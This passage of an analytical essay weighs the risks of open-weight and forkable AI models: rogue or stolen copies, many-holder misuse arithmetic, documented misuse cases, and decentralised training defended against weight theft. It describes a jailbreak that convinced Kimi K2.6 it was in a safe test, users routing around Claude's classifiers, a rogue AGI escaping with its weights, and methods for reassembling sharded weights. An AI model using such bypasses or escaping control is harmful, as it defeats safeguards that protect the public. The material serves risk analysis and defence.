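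The lag before copies catch up with the original can fail to protect people even when everyone acts promptly. Toner worries about very fast progress, with several new threats arriving within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval. She also suggests that someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would be worse than a short lag, because attackers would already have the files and could apply the technique the day they learned of it. A thief who steals a frontier model's weights doesn't have to wait either.

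And defenders may waste the time. Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten essay, argues that the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them. He is fairly relaxed about this for human misuse, because he expects AI to make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A small attack would then probably come first and frighten governments into banning open weights. He admits that the strongest objection is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt a small attack in between.

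Waiting for a small attack before imposing a ban has another problem. A ban can't undo earlier downloads, so it comes in time only if the models in circulation by then are still well below the catastrophe threshold. With public models only half a year behind, a government that spends a year debating the ban would face models more capable than the ones that prompted it.

### What a rogue copy is worth

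A copy falls behind the original because it lacks the computing power and people to improve it, but money could buy both. Xu and Shulman (2021) argue in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* that the weights of a sufficiently advanced AI would be worth a fortune. They consider an AI that escapes with its own weights, but a human who stole the weights would have the same thing to sell.

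Xu and Shulman imagine that a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AGI called Alice, and that a copy of Alice escapes. Alpha seems to have an overwhelming advantage, with between a hundred and a million times the copy's resources. They compare the copy to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if he doubled his wealth relative to the fund's every year, he would need 13 years to catch up.

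But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, and a rival would pay for them. With those included, he may have taken closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. Alice's weights are like the strategies, because a rival company, Beta, could use them to enter Alpha's market without spending a trillion dollars on training.

To put a price on the weights, Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times its training cost, that competition from Beta would halve the profits, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. The weights are then worth:

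low estimate: $1 trillion × ½ × 10% = $50 billion

high estimate: $3 trillion × ½ × 50% = $750 billion

Xu and Shulman give $1.5 trillion as the top of the range, which appears to leave out the halving, but their conclusion doesn't depend on the difference. If investors see that AGI will soon do most of the world's work, they will put enormous sums into it. The market for models like Alice will then be a sizeable part of the world economy, and a rogue copy would take a share of that market with it wherever it went.

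The weakest assumption is that competition only halves the profits. Ben Pace, commenting on the essay, pointed out that two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu agreed that in theory the price should fall to the cost of serving one more customer, which is very low for software. He said he had looked for data and found none.

The argument is much weaker if there are many legitimate copies. Nobody would pay a rogue copy of K3 for its weights, because anyone can download them. Even a copy of a closed frontier model is worth only what it adds to the best free model, and that advantage lasts about as long as free models take to catch up. Suppose a monopoly on the frontier model earns its owner $10 billion a month more than free models would, and free models catch up in four months. On the same assumptions about competition and market share,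 the stolen weights are worth $2 billion to $10 billion, enough to make a thief very rich but far less than a significant share of the world economy.

The copy could also try to earn money by working. Here too it would compete with every other copy of a similar model, so customers would pay it little more than the cost of the chips it ran on. Its income would depend on how many chips it controlled, and Alpha would control far more.

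In the summer of 2026, customers were still paying for better models even though free ones were available. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue. If customers pay that much when decent substitutes are free to download, a lead of a few months may be worth more than the calculation above suggests. They may also be paying for things that a thief can't take, such as Anthropic's servers, its support staff and an enforceable contract.

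Other readers of Xu and Shulman objected to measuring a rogue copy by its wealth at all. Donald Hobson argued that a small party can sabotage, steal from or trick a much richer one, and Daniel Kokotajlo cited the conquistadors' victories over far larger forces. These objections are strongest for a superintelligent AI, but wealth is also a bad measure of how dangerous a person with a downloaded model is. Once thousands of people have the same weights, another copy has almost no market value, yet it helps an attacker just as much as the only copy would.

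## How much danger one person with a copy poses

Goertzel's claim depends on the premise that when people can run copies freely, the worst person who has one determines the level of risk. Two arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom make this premise plausible, though neither shows how large the risk is.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 WIRED interview, *Technology That Could End Humanity*, Bostrom compared the history of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains one.

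Bostrom's paper on the hypothesis, published the same year, includes a thought experiment about "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and few states can build the industrial plants that make them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only everyday materials such as glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people a few do, and all of them would have had the means.

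"By default" refers to what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, police can't reliably stop small groups from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns, and states can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too. A vulnerable world would have to leave this condition to survive, which Bostrom thinks would take much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He doesn't claim that our world is vulnerable.

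A forkable AI could have the same effect as the bomb in the thought experiment if it made some other weapon nearly as easy to build.

The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical in his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs or hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though people often warn that they do. He also thought it risky to design policy around very unlikely extreme cases. His request for data is fair, but a black ball wouldn't show up in any data series until someone had drawn it.

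### The unilateralist's curse

People who mean well can also cause a disaster. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best, but each judges the action's value with some error. If everyone follows their own judgement, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic member approves of it, and a bigger group is likely to have a more optimistic member.

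Suppose publishing a certain model would be harmful, with a value of −1 on some scale, and developers' honest estimates of that value form a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking publication would be good. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people who could each act alone give weight to what the others think before doing so. Companies that publish model weights mostly don't do this. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can, after minimal evaluation, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

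The unilateralist's curse mainly applies to decisions about publishing, because it concerns honest mistakes. Someone who downloads a model to kill people isn't making a mistake that talking to colleagues would correct. The danger from such people depends on how many there are and how likely each is to succeed.

### The many-holders calculation

Suppose that N people hold copies, and that each independently has a chance q of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that all of them fail to cause one is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

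P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is 1 in 100,000, this gives:

| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

By these numbers, a hundred people with copies would pose a tolerable risk, but a hundred thousand would be a disaster, even though each person is equally dangerous in both cases.

Real holders differ enormously. If each has their own q, the total risk is close to the sum of the q's, as long as that sum is small. The worst holder therefore determines the risk only if that person accounts for most of the sum. Suppose 9,999 doctors, students and programmers each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and one skilled terrorist has a 1 in 100 chance. The terrorist accounts for 99.9% of the risk. If instead all ten thousand had a 1 in 100,000 chance, arresting any one of them would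 barely reduce the risk. Goertzel's premise is therefore nearly right if the combination of motive and skill is very rare, which it probably is for mass murder.

This also means the number of downloads is a bad guide to N. Nearly everyone who downloads a model has a q of practically zero. Once weights are public, N should be the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe and can afford to run the model. A second open-weight model with similar abilities adds very few such people.

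### When holders succeed or fail together

Copies of the same model have the same knowledge and make the same mistakes, so the holders' chances aren't independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model knows enough to make some attack feasible, in which case q is 1 in 10,000 for every holder. Otherwise q is zero. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the results change:

10,000 holders: 0.1 × 63% = 6.3%, instead of 9.5%

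100,000 holders: 0.1 × nearly 100% = 10%, instead of 63%

So a shared model makes a catastrophe less likely than the simple formula suggests. But if the model contains enough knowledge, 100,000 holders would carry out about ten successful attacks a year on average, which might overwhelm a government that could cope with one.

Holders also affect each other's q. Someone who works out a method can post it online, which raises everyone else's q. A failed attack can lower q by alerting the police and the companies that sell the materials.

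### From having a copy to doing harm

Nobody knows q, the chance that a given holder causes a catastrophe in a given year, even to within a factor of a thousand. So far no one is known to have used an AI model to cause a catastrophe, but q could still be dangerously high. By a standard statistical rule, if something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n. A year without a catastrophe among 10,000 holders counts as 10,000 trials, so q could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the same number of holders would have a 95% chance of producing a catastrophe the following year.

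There are good reasons to think the true figure is far lower, but the number of years without catastrophic misuse isn't one of them. Such years with weak models are also poor evidence about strong ones. Özcan and colleagues warn against mistaking the absence of catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety. That goes a little too far, since each year without it is some evidence, but they are right that it isn't much.

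It is more informative to break q into steps. An attacker has to decide to act, make a plan, get materials, make the weapon work and avoid discovery, and q is the product of the chances of getting through each step. In an invented example:

- 1 in 10,000 holders tries.
- 1 in 10 of those gets the materials.
- 1 in 20 of those makes the weapon work.
- Half of those avoid discovery until it is too late.

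This makes q, the chance that one holder causes a catastrophe in a given year, 2.5 in ten million. For 10,000 holders together, the chance is 0.25% a year. If a better model raises the chance of making the weapon work from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2, the combined chance rises tenfold, to 2.5%.

An AI model can help someone plan and correct mistakes, but it can't supply the materials. In this example, a rule that made the materials ten times harder to get would cancel the entire increase. It would also work against every copy, including those nobody knows about.

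The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard the later steps can be. It had plenty of money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, the strain was harmless and apparently made nobody ill. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground two years later killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have. This history is reassuring about attackers without AI, but less so about attackers with it, because a patient expert adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes.

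### Evidence from biology

The best direct test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic code. One group could use language models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet.

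The main outcome was whether people completed the whole process. In the AI group 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis of the pooled results, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

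The trial suggests that a mid-2025 model didn't make beginners competent at virology. But only about nine people completed the process, so the trial could have missed a small or moderate effect. Models have also improved since. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, and outscored the human experts who had taken it. Good written answers don't necessarily help a beginner do the lab work, which is why the trial was worth running, but nobody seems to have published a comparable one with 2026 models.

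Anthropic's September 2026 report on AI misuse describes five real cases in biology. None involved an obvious beginner.

In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model.

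Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones, which Anthropic thinks gave only limited help with data analysis and study design. In the third case, a user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the research was explicitly about weakening the virus. The last two cases involved designing toxins, largely for medical purposes, and the classifiers allowed most of that work.

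Anthropic describes these users as working scientists and doesn't claim they meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company couldn't tell whether the research had a legitimate purpose.

These cases are weak evidence about lone attackers, since most of the people involved had institutional backing and several had state support. They are better evidence that trained scientists want AI for risky research and will go to some trouble to get it. Any of them who did mean harm would already have many of the practical skills that the novices in the trial lacked. Modest help might then raise their q more than a beginner's, but the trial did not test this.

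### Evidence from hacking

The record of misuse by hackers is much longer and includes real victims. Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now sustain campaigns that needed many skilled people a year earlier.

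This is roughly the trend Hanson hadn't seen, at least for hacking, though a company's selection of its most notable cases isn't a data series.

All these attackers used a closed model, and there are fewer documented attacks with open ones. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that sent written instructions to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and ran the commands it got back. The attackers, whom CERT-UA tentatively linked to Russian military intelligence, used a copy hosted through Hugging Face rather than a private one. Other hackers may be using private copies unnoticed. Investigators could see LAMEHUG's use of AI because the malware had to contact a public service, but a hacker who writes malware with a model at home leaves no such trace.

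The attacks so far have been crimes and espionage, well short of catastrophe. Worse may be possible, since intruders at one energy company claimed they could control the current in customers' electric-car chargers. But killing a thousand people would be much harder for a lone actor with a copy than stealing from a thousand companies.

### What nobody can see in a private copy

Anthropic found its cases because it could see what people asked Claude. In the chikungunya case, one blocked request led investigators to the whole platform. They banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the users' location, and warned governments and other AI companies. A group in northern Yemen split its work on rocket guidance software across many sessions to hide the purpose, but Anthropic still noticed. If these people had run Kimi K3 on their own machines, no developer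 would have seen their requests or had accounts to ban.

CBS News reports that researchers at the security company Mindgard persuaded Moonshot's model Kimi K2.6 that it was in a safe testing environment, after which it produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. It then set up an assistant with even fewer restrictions. Nobody seems to have checked whether the instructions would work, so the test is better evidence that the model will answer such requests than that it can answer them correctly. Anyone could do the same with a private copy without Moonshot finding out.

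Developers of closed models miss a lot too. The operator of the chikungunya platform was using Claude again within days of the ban. Some of the platform's traffic went through a service that keeps no record of what users write. One of the ShinyHunters attackers worked for about three weeks with a key stolen from a victim's account. The group in Yemen had already built simulation software that could run offline without Claude. A researcher in China used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences and also ran a model on an internal network.

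Losing a Claude account sets such people back only by the difference between Claude and the next best model available to them. Good open-weight models make that difference smaller, so they weaken a closed developer's bans even against attackers who would have preferred the closed model.

### Harm that spreads and harm that can be repaired

A pathogen keeps doing harm after the attacker has stopped. If each infected person infects two others after five days, and nothing slows the spread, one case leads to about 1,000 new infections on day 50 and about a million on day 100. Amodei, responding for Anthropic to the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, worries that capable models could let people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic weapons. He thinks defence would take years even in the best case, and gives the American Covid-19 vaccine programme as the example.

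Software is easier to defend than the human body because one fix can protect every machine that installs it, at almost no extra cost. A defender with the same model as the attacker can also search the code first and repair the flaws the model finds. In biology, the same model doesn't let a defender make repairs this way, because knowing how a virus exploits the immune system doesn't let anyone update eight billion immune systems.

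Some harm from hacking does spread by itself. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage around the world. Microsoft had published a fix for a flaw it exploited three months before the attack, but many victims hadn't installed it. Companies could rebuild their computers afterwards, though, which makes the damage less permanent than deaths in a pandemic.

Goertzel's premise is therefore most convincing for pathogens, where one success by one person could be enough. His proposal is also weakest here, since he concedes that an AI a tenth as capable as his network might be enough to make a pathogen. He points out that a defender, unlike the attacker, has to be good enough in every field to detect, trace and contain an attack, and that even the fastest response can't undo a pathogen's release. He adds that keeping an AI secret wouldn't reliably prevent such an attack either,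 because of espionage and reverse engineering.

His concession also means that a single catastrophe threshold is not enough. A detached copy may be far too weak to bring down a country's power grid but still strong enough to help a biologist work on a virus. A system could then meet his safety condition for hacking but not for biology.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The release of Kimi K3 turned these questions into a political dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation. On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by the time Microsoft stopped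 taking signatures.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. Closed models can also be unsafe, because intruders can breach them and outsiders can't see some of the ways they fail. If everyone depends on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure.

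The breach of Hugging Face that month is the best example in their favour. A closed developer's agents caused it, and an open model helped to resolve it after closed models had blocked the company's investigation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* identifies the open model as GLM-5.2. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, expects the first serious AI incident to happen inside a leading company, probably while it is testing a new model, and considers open weights the mildest of the AI risks.

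But the breach involved software, where defenders gain most from having the same tools as attackers. An open model can help a security team analyse an intrusion in a few days, but it can't speed up vaccine manufacture nearly as much. For biology, Anthropic has concluded that the only safe way to provide the strongest abilities is to limit them to vetted users.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists are unlikely to be among those businesses. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, and that risk is the same whether or not the weights are public.

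To deal with misuse, he wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. But the tests would achieve nothing unless models that fail them stay unpublished, so his plan would sometimes prevent a company from publishing a model's weights. That could help the closed developers it competes with, including his own company.

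### Marginal risk and tiered release

Supporters of open weights often ask for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They compare an open model with existing means, such as web searches and closed models, and take existing defences into account. If q₀ is a would-be attacker's chance of success with existing means and q₁ is their chance with the open model, then for N such people and small chances:

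added risk ≈ N × (q₁ − q₀)

The trial by Hong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much difference the models make for beginners in biology. If the models made success on one step 1.4 times as likely and changed nothing else, they would add 40% to the earlier risk, which was probably very small. On that evidence, there was little reason to restrict models like those of mid-2025.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models was a test of this kind, and it has the same weakness, which is that q₀ rises with every new open model. The test would avoid this if q₀ stayed fixed at what people could do before open models gave any real help. Developers also couldn't then excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's.

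Several proposals fall between banning open weights and publishing everything. Özcan and colleagues want a tiered system that ties openness to demonstrated safety, with developers publishing weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting American developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

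In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that an American ban on open-weight models would leave the world with Chinese ones that may be more dangerous. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also wants it to share with China methods for making open models safer, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

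All of these people accept some form of testing, so they mainly disagree about who has to prove what, and when. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Özcan and colleagues think waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

The signatories' standard is reasonable for most hacking, because the damage usually starts small and defenders can repair it, especially if they get the strongest models some months before everyone else. It is a poor standard for pathogens, because the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic, and by then thousands of people might have copies of the model. A model that gives substantial help with pathogens should stay unpublished even if nobody has yet misused one like it. Tighter control of laboratory materials would reduce the danger from models that are already public.

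Even that narrow rule would be hard to keep, because a single capable developer with a more optimistic view of the risk could publish the weights, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The rule would therefore have to bind Chinese developers as well as American ones.

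## Systems in which nobody holds a whole copy

If many people's computers trained and ran a model together, each holding one part of its weights, no complete copy would exist for anyone to publish, leak or steal. Goertzel's recommendation depends on this arrangement not making the model much less capable.

Keeping a closed model on well-guarded servers already makes it hard to fork, with almost no loss of capability. A lone actor can't take a copy, but the developer still has a complete one, and a patient state might get one too. Goertzel wants a system that even its own operators can't copy, which is much harder to build.

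### Training a model on other people's computers

A language model processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. The simplest way to split a model is therefore to give each computer a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Each computer runs its stage and passes the resulting activations to the next computer. In training, corrections then travel back through the stages.

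People can train a model together without splitting it among themselves. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, open to anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. A program checked each participant's work by measuring whether it improved the model's predictions. Every participant had a full copy, and the team published the weights afterwards, so the model is as forkable as any other downloadable model.

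Covenant-72B is roughly as good as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from 2023. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (67.1% to 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% to 84.3%). Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text.

Pluralis Research, a company that builds software for joint training, split its model across machines. From 14 May to 23 June 2026 it trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that outsiders contributed 330 machines over the 40 days, up to about 60 at a time. More than half had an Nvidia gaming card, either an RTX 4090 or a 5090. Training continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

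The main obstacle was the speed of the connections between computers. For one text of 4,096 tokens, the activations passing from one stage to the next would have been 671 megabits. Sending them at 200 megabits per second, the minimum speed Pluralis accepted, would have taken over three seconds, while a typical contributor's machine needed less than 0.3 seconds for the calculation. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that a hundredth as many numbers could describe the activations. Machines running the same stage also had to keep their weights similar, so they averaged 5% of them every 20 training steps.

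With these savings, the network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s training a similar model, so it would need about 1.6 times as much computing power to train at the same speed. Its training loss, a measure of prediction errors, stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre. However, Pluralis used the same compression in the comparison run, which was less than half as long. The result is good evidence that unreliable home computers did little harm, but it doesn't show how much harm the compression did.

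The larger problem is scale. Pluralis-8B took 3.1 × 10²² operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model a few months behind the frontier at release, took about 190 times as many, which would have taken the Pluralis network 20 years. Avraham and colleagues argue that bigger models suit this kind of training better, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculation within them. That would make slow connections less of a problem, but contributors would still have to supply 190 times as much computing, and only 612 different internet addresses tried to join the Pluralis run.

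Running a finished model this way is easier than training one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) cites a speed of up to six tokens per second for Petals, an earlier system for running a 70-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines. Hyperstack's rented cluster ran Kimi K3, a far more capable model, at about the same speed for a single user. Petals did nothing to stop participants from copying the weights.

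### Who could have copied Pluralis-8B

Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has the full weights in their system. That was true of the contributors, but apparently not of Pluralis. The company had its own machines in all seven stages and saved the weights to cloud storage every 500 steps, so it could have assembled the whole model.

Contributors could join only the five middle stages, which contain 20 of the model's 32 layers. Someone who collected all five would still lack 12 layers and the parts that turn words into numbers and back. This protects the model from outsiders, but in the same way a closed developer does, by keeping part of the model on the company's own machines.

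A network that opened every stage to outsiders would be exposed to what Long and colleagues call a piecewise Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many participants. The attacker joins, copies whichever stage the network assigns, leaves, and returns under another name until they have every stage. Frequent returns wouldn't look suspicious, since 106 of the 208 clients that Pluralis admitted came back at least once. Copying a stage isn't hard, because it sits in the memory of a computer the attacker owns.

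### Making old shards useless

Long and colleagues, who also work at Pluralis, propose to change the shards continually so that pieces from different times don't fit together. In a toy model with two stages, the first stage multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the model multiplies by 15. Doubling the first number and halving the second changes the stages to 6 and 2.5, but the model still multiplies by 15. A later change could instead multiply the original 3 by 8 and divide the original 5 by 8, giving 24 and 0.625, which also multiply to 15. An attacker who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the later one would have 6 and 0.625, which together multiply by 3.75 instead of 15.

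A real stage contains large tables of numbers, called matrices. Let V be the last matrix in one stage and U the first matrix in the next. The holder of the first stage generates a random matrix M and its inverse M⁻¹, which undoes whatever M does. It sends these to the holder of the next stage, and they make two replacements:

V becomes VM

U becomes M⁻¹U

The product of the new matrices is VMM⁻¹U = VU, as before, so the model's answers don't change. Both machines then delete M. The changes accumulate because each one applies to weights that already include all the earlier ones. In the tests, the weights changed every 30 seconds, so someone who copied one stage at nine o'clock and its neighbour at ten would be missing the combined effect of 120 random matrices.

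An attacker in the network sees the matrix from the latest change, which is enough to reconcile neighbouring stages copied one period apart. To make this harder, the network requires every newcomer to wait two periods before getting a stage.

### The odds of collecting a matching set

Suppose the model has S stages and R machines run each stage in parallel, so the network has R × S places to fill. Let p be the attacker's share of all available machines, and let T be the number of periods the attacker takes part in. A new period starts whenever the matrices change. Long and colleagues assume that the network fills places at random from a pool of machines much larger than the number of places.

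Without the changes, the attacker's chance of having copied every stage is about:

(pRT)ˢ

Here pRT is the number of times the attacker can expect to get any particular stage, and the power of S is there because they need all of them. With the changes, Long and colleagues calculate that the attacker has to get every stage within three consecutive periods. The chance becomes about:

(T − 2)(3pR)ˢ

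T − 2 is the number of three-period windows, and 3pR is roughly the chance of getting a particular stage within one of them.

If an attacker has one machine in a thousand (p = 0.001) and a model has eight stages with four machines on each (S = 8, R = 4), the attacker's exact chance without the changes is 2.6% after 250 periods, or about two hours, and 99.7% after 2,000 periods, or about 17 hours. With the changes, it is about 1 in 10 trillion after two hours and 1 in a trillion after 17. The approximate formula without changes gives 1 after 250 periods, but it works only when pRT is well below 1.

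This protection weakens quickly as the attacker's share grows. For the same model over 250 periods, the exact version of the second formula gives:

| Attacker's share of the machines | Chance of a matching set |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 145,000 |
| 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 8.3% | Over 99.9% |

In the last row, 3pR equals 1 and the approximate formula gives 248, which can't be a probability. Long and colleagues assume an honest majority, but in this example an attacker needs far fewer than half of the machines.

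They also suggest that the chance stays small even over very long periods if 3pR is below about 0.2, but this depends on how many stages the model is split into. With eight stages, an attacker at that limit, with 1.7% of the machines, would have about a 73% chance of success over a year with changes every 30 seconds. With 16 stages, the chance would be around one in 600,000.

A small share can also mean very few machines. If 160 machines compete for the 32 places in the example, 8.3% is about 13 machines. The attacker would need several machines anyway to run the stolen model.

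These figures are pessimistic because they assume that the network reassigns every place in each period. Long and colleagues propose that machines keep their stage once assigned, and that those that have waited longest get priority. An attacker would then get far fewer draws. But the safety of the weights would depend at least as much on these rules, and on noticing that 13 machines belong to one person, as on the random matrices. The matrices don't help at all if the attacker has a machine in every stage at once, because shards from the same moment fit together. In the Pluralis run, 176 operators supplied the 330 outside machines, so it was normal for an operator to have more than one.

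### Tests of the method

Long and colleagues first tested whether the changes leave a model intact by applying 10,000 of them to two open models, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with one billion. At 32-bit precision, the models predicted text as well as before. At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models were useless, unless the machine kept a more precise copy on disk and applied the changes to that copy. For the Llama model, a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use.

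They also trained versions of GPT-2, an older language model, with and without the changes. The largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. With random matrices that only rotate or reflect the activations, the final results were almost identical to those without the changes.

One experiment simulated theft by stitching together Llama layers from different periods. The stitched model predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. Repairing it by fine-tuning took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch, and about 80% for a higher target quality. An attacker with a full set of mismatched shards would therefore save some, but not most, of the computing needed for training.

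Training Kimi K2.5 would cost about $8 million at Hyperstack's prices, so if the same proportion held, the repair would cost nearly $5 million. A lone actor couldn't afford that, but a state easily could. Long and colleagues think that even a repair costing 10% of the original training would probably be beyond individual attackers and small coalitions. For K2.5, that would be about $800,000, within the budget of the criminal syndicate in RAND's ranking.

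Long and colleagues ran all their tests as simulations on a single machine, and didn't test attacks that learn secrets from a computer's timing or memory use. They did consider an attacker who could calculate the missing matrix by feeding the network the same inputs at two different times and comparing the activations. As a defence, they propose comparing each machine's outputs with its past behaviour and with other machines on the same stage, then expelling any machine whose outputs look wrong.

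An attacker may not need identical inputs, though. Rotating a large cloud of points doesn't change its shape, so the direction in which activations vary most on Monday should correspond to the direction in which they vary most on Tuesday. An attacker who recorded enough ordinary traffic at both times could match these directions and estimate the rotation. The estimate might be rough with thousands of dimensions, but repairing the model with it could take much less compute than fine-tuning the mismatched pieces without it. This is a conjecture, and none of the attacks in the paper uses this method. An independent team should test it before anyone relies on the 60% figure.

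The method also doesn't yet fit the system that Pluralis ran in public. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, a common training procedure that keeps a running average of squared corrections. Squaring removes the plus and minus signs, so that average can't be updated when the matrices change. Long and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different procedure, Muon. The compression could be another difficulty, because it relies on all stages describing activations in one shared set of coordinates, while the random matrices are meant to keep stages from sharing lasting coordinates. There may be a way to combine the two, but neither paper reports doing so.

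### Goertzel's thin secret layer

Goertzel's proposal, which he calls cryptographic laterality, is meant to protect something much smaller than a full set of weights. His Hyperon framework reasons partly in logical steps, and at any point there are a huge number of possible next steps. Goertzel considers choosing a good one, which he calls inference control, the hardest part of making such a system intelligent.

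Hyperon is supposed to learn this skill from experience. It reasons slowly and badly at first, records which choices led to progress, and uses the patterns it finds to guide the next round. The patterns it learns in biology, finance and other fields then combine into more general ones. Goertzel expects the combined controller to be much better than any that has learned from a single field. He doesn't want any machine to hold a complete copy of it.

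He would do this with secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that mean nothing separately. Suppose three computers share the number 7, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. They could hold 61, 80 and 66, which add up to 207, or 07. Any two of these pieces could belong to any secret from 0 to 99. If the computers also share the number 5 as 12, 40 and 53, each can add its own two pieces to get 73, 20 and 19. These add up to 112, or 12, so the computers have added 7 and 5 without any of them learning either number.

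Secure multiparty computation extends this to any calculation. The computers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply two of them, and many more messages to compare them. Some versions need only a set number of the shares, such as any 60 out of 100.

In Goertzel's design, most of the knowledge and reasoning stays outside the shared secret computation and runs at normal speed. Only the high-value control decisions go through it, and it reveals one narrow instruction at a time. An instruction might specify where to send a sub-question, which premise to request, or how to weigh two conclusions, or it might tell the network to refuse the task. Low-risk questions would need no secret computation, while the most dangerous kinds would need agreement from a broad group of machines and a human review.

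### What secret computation costs

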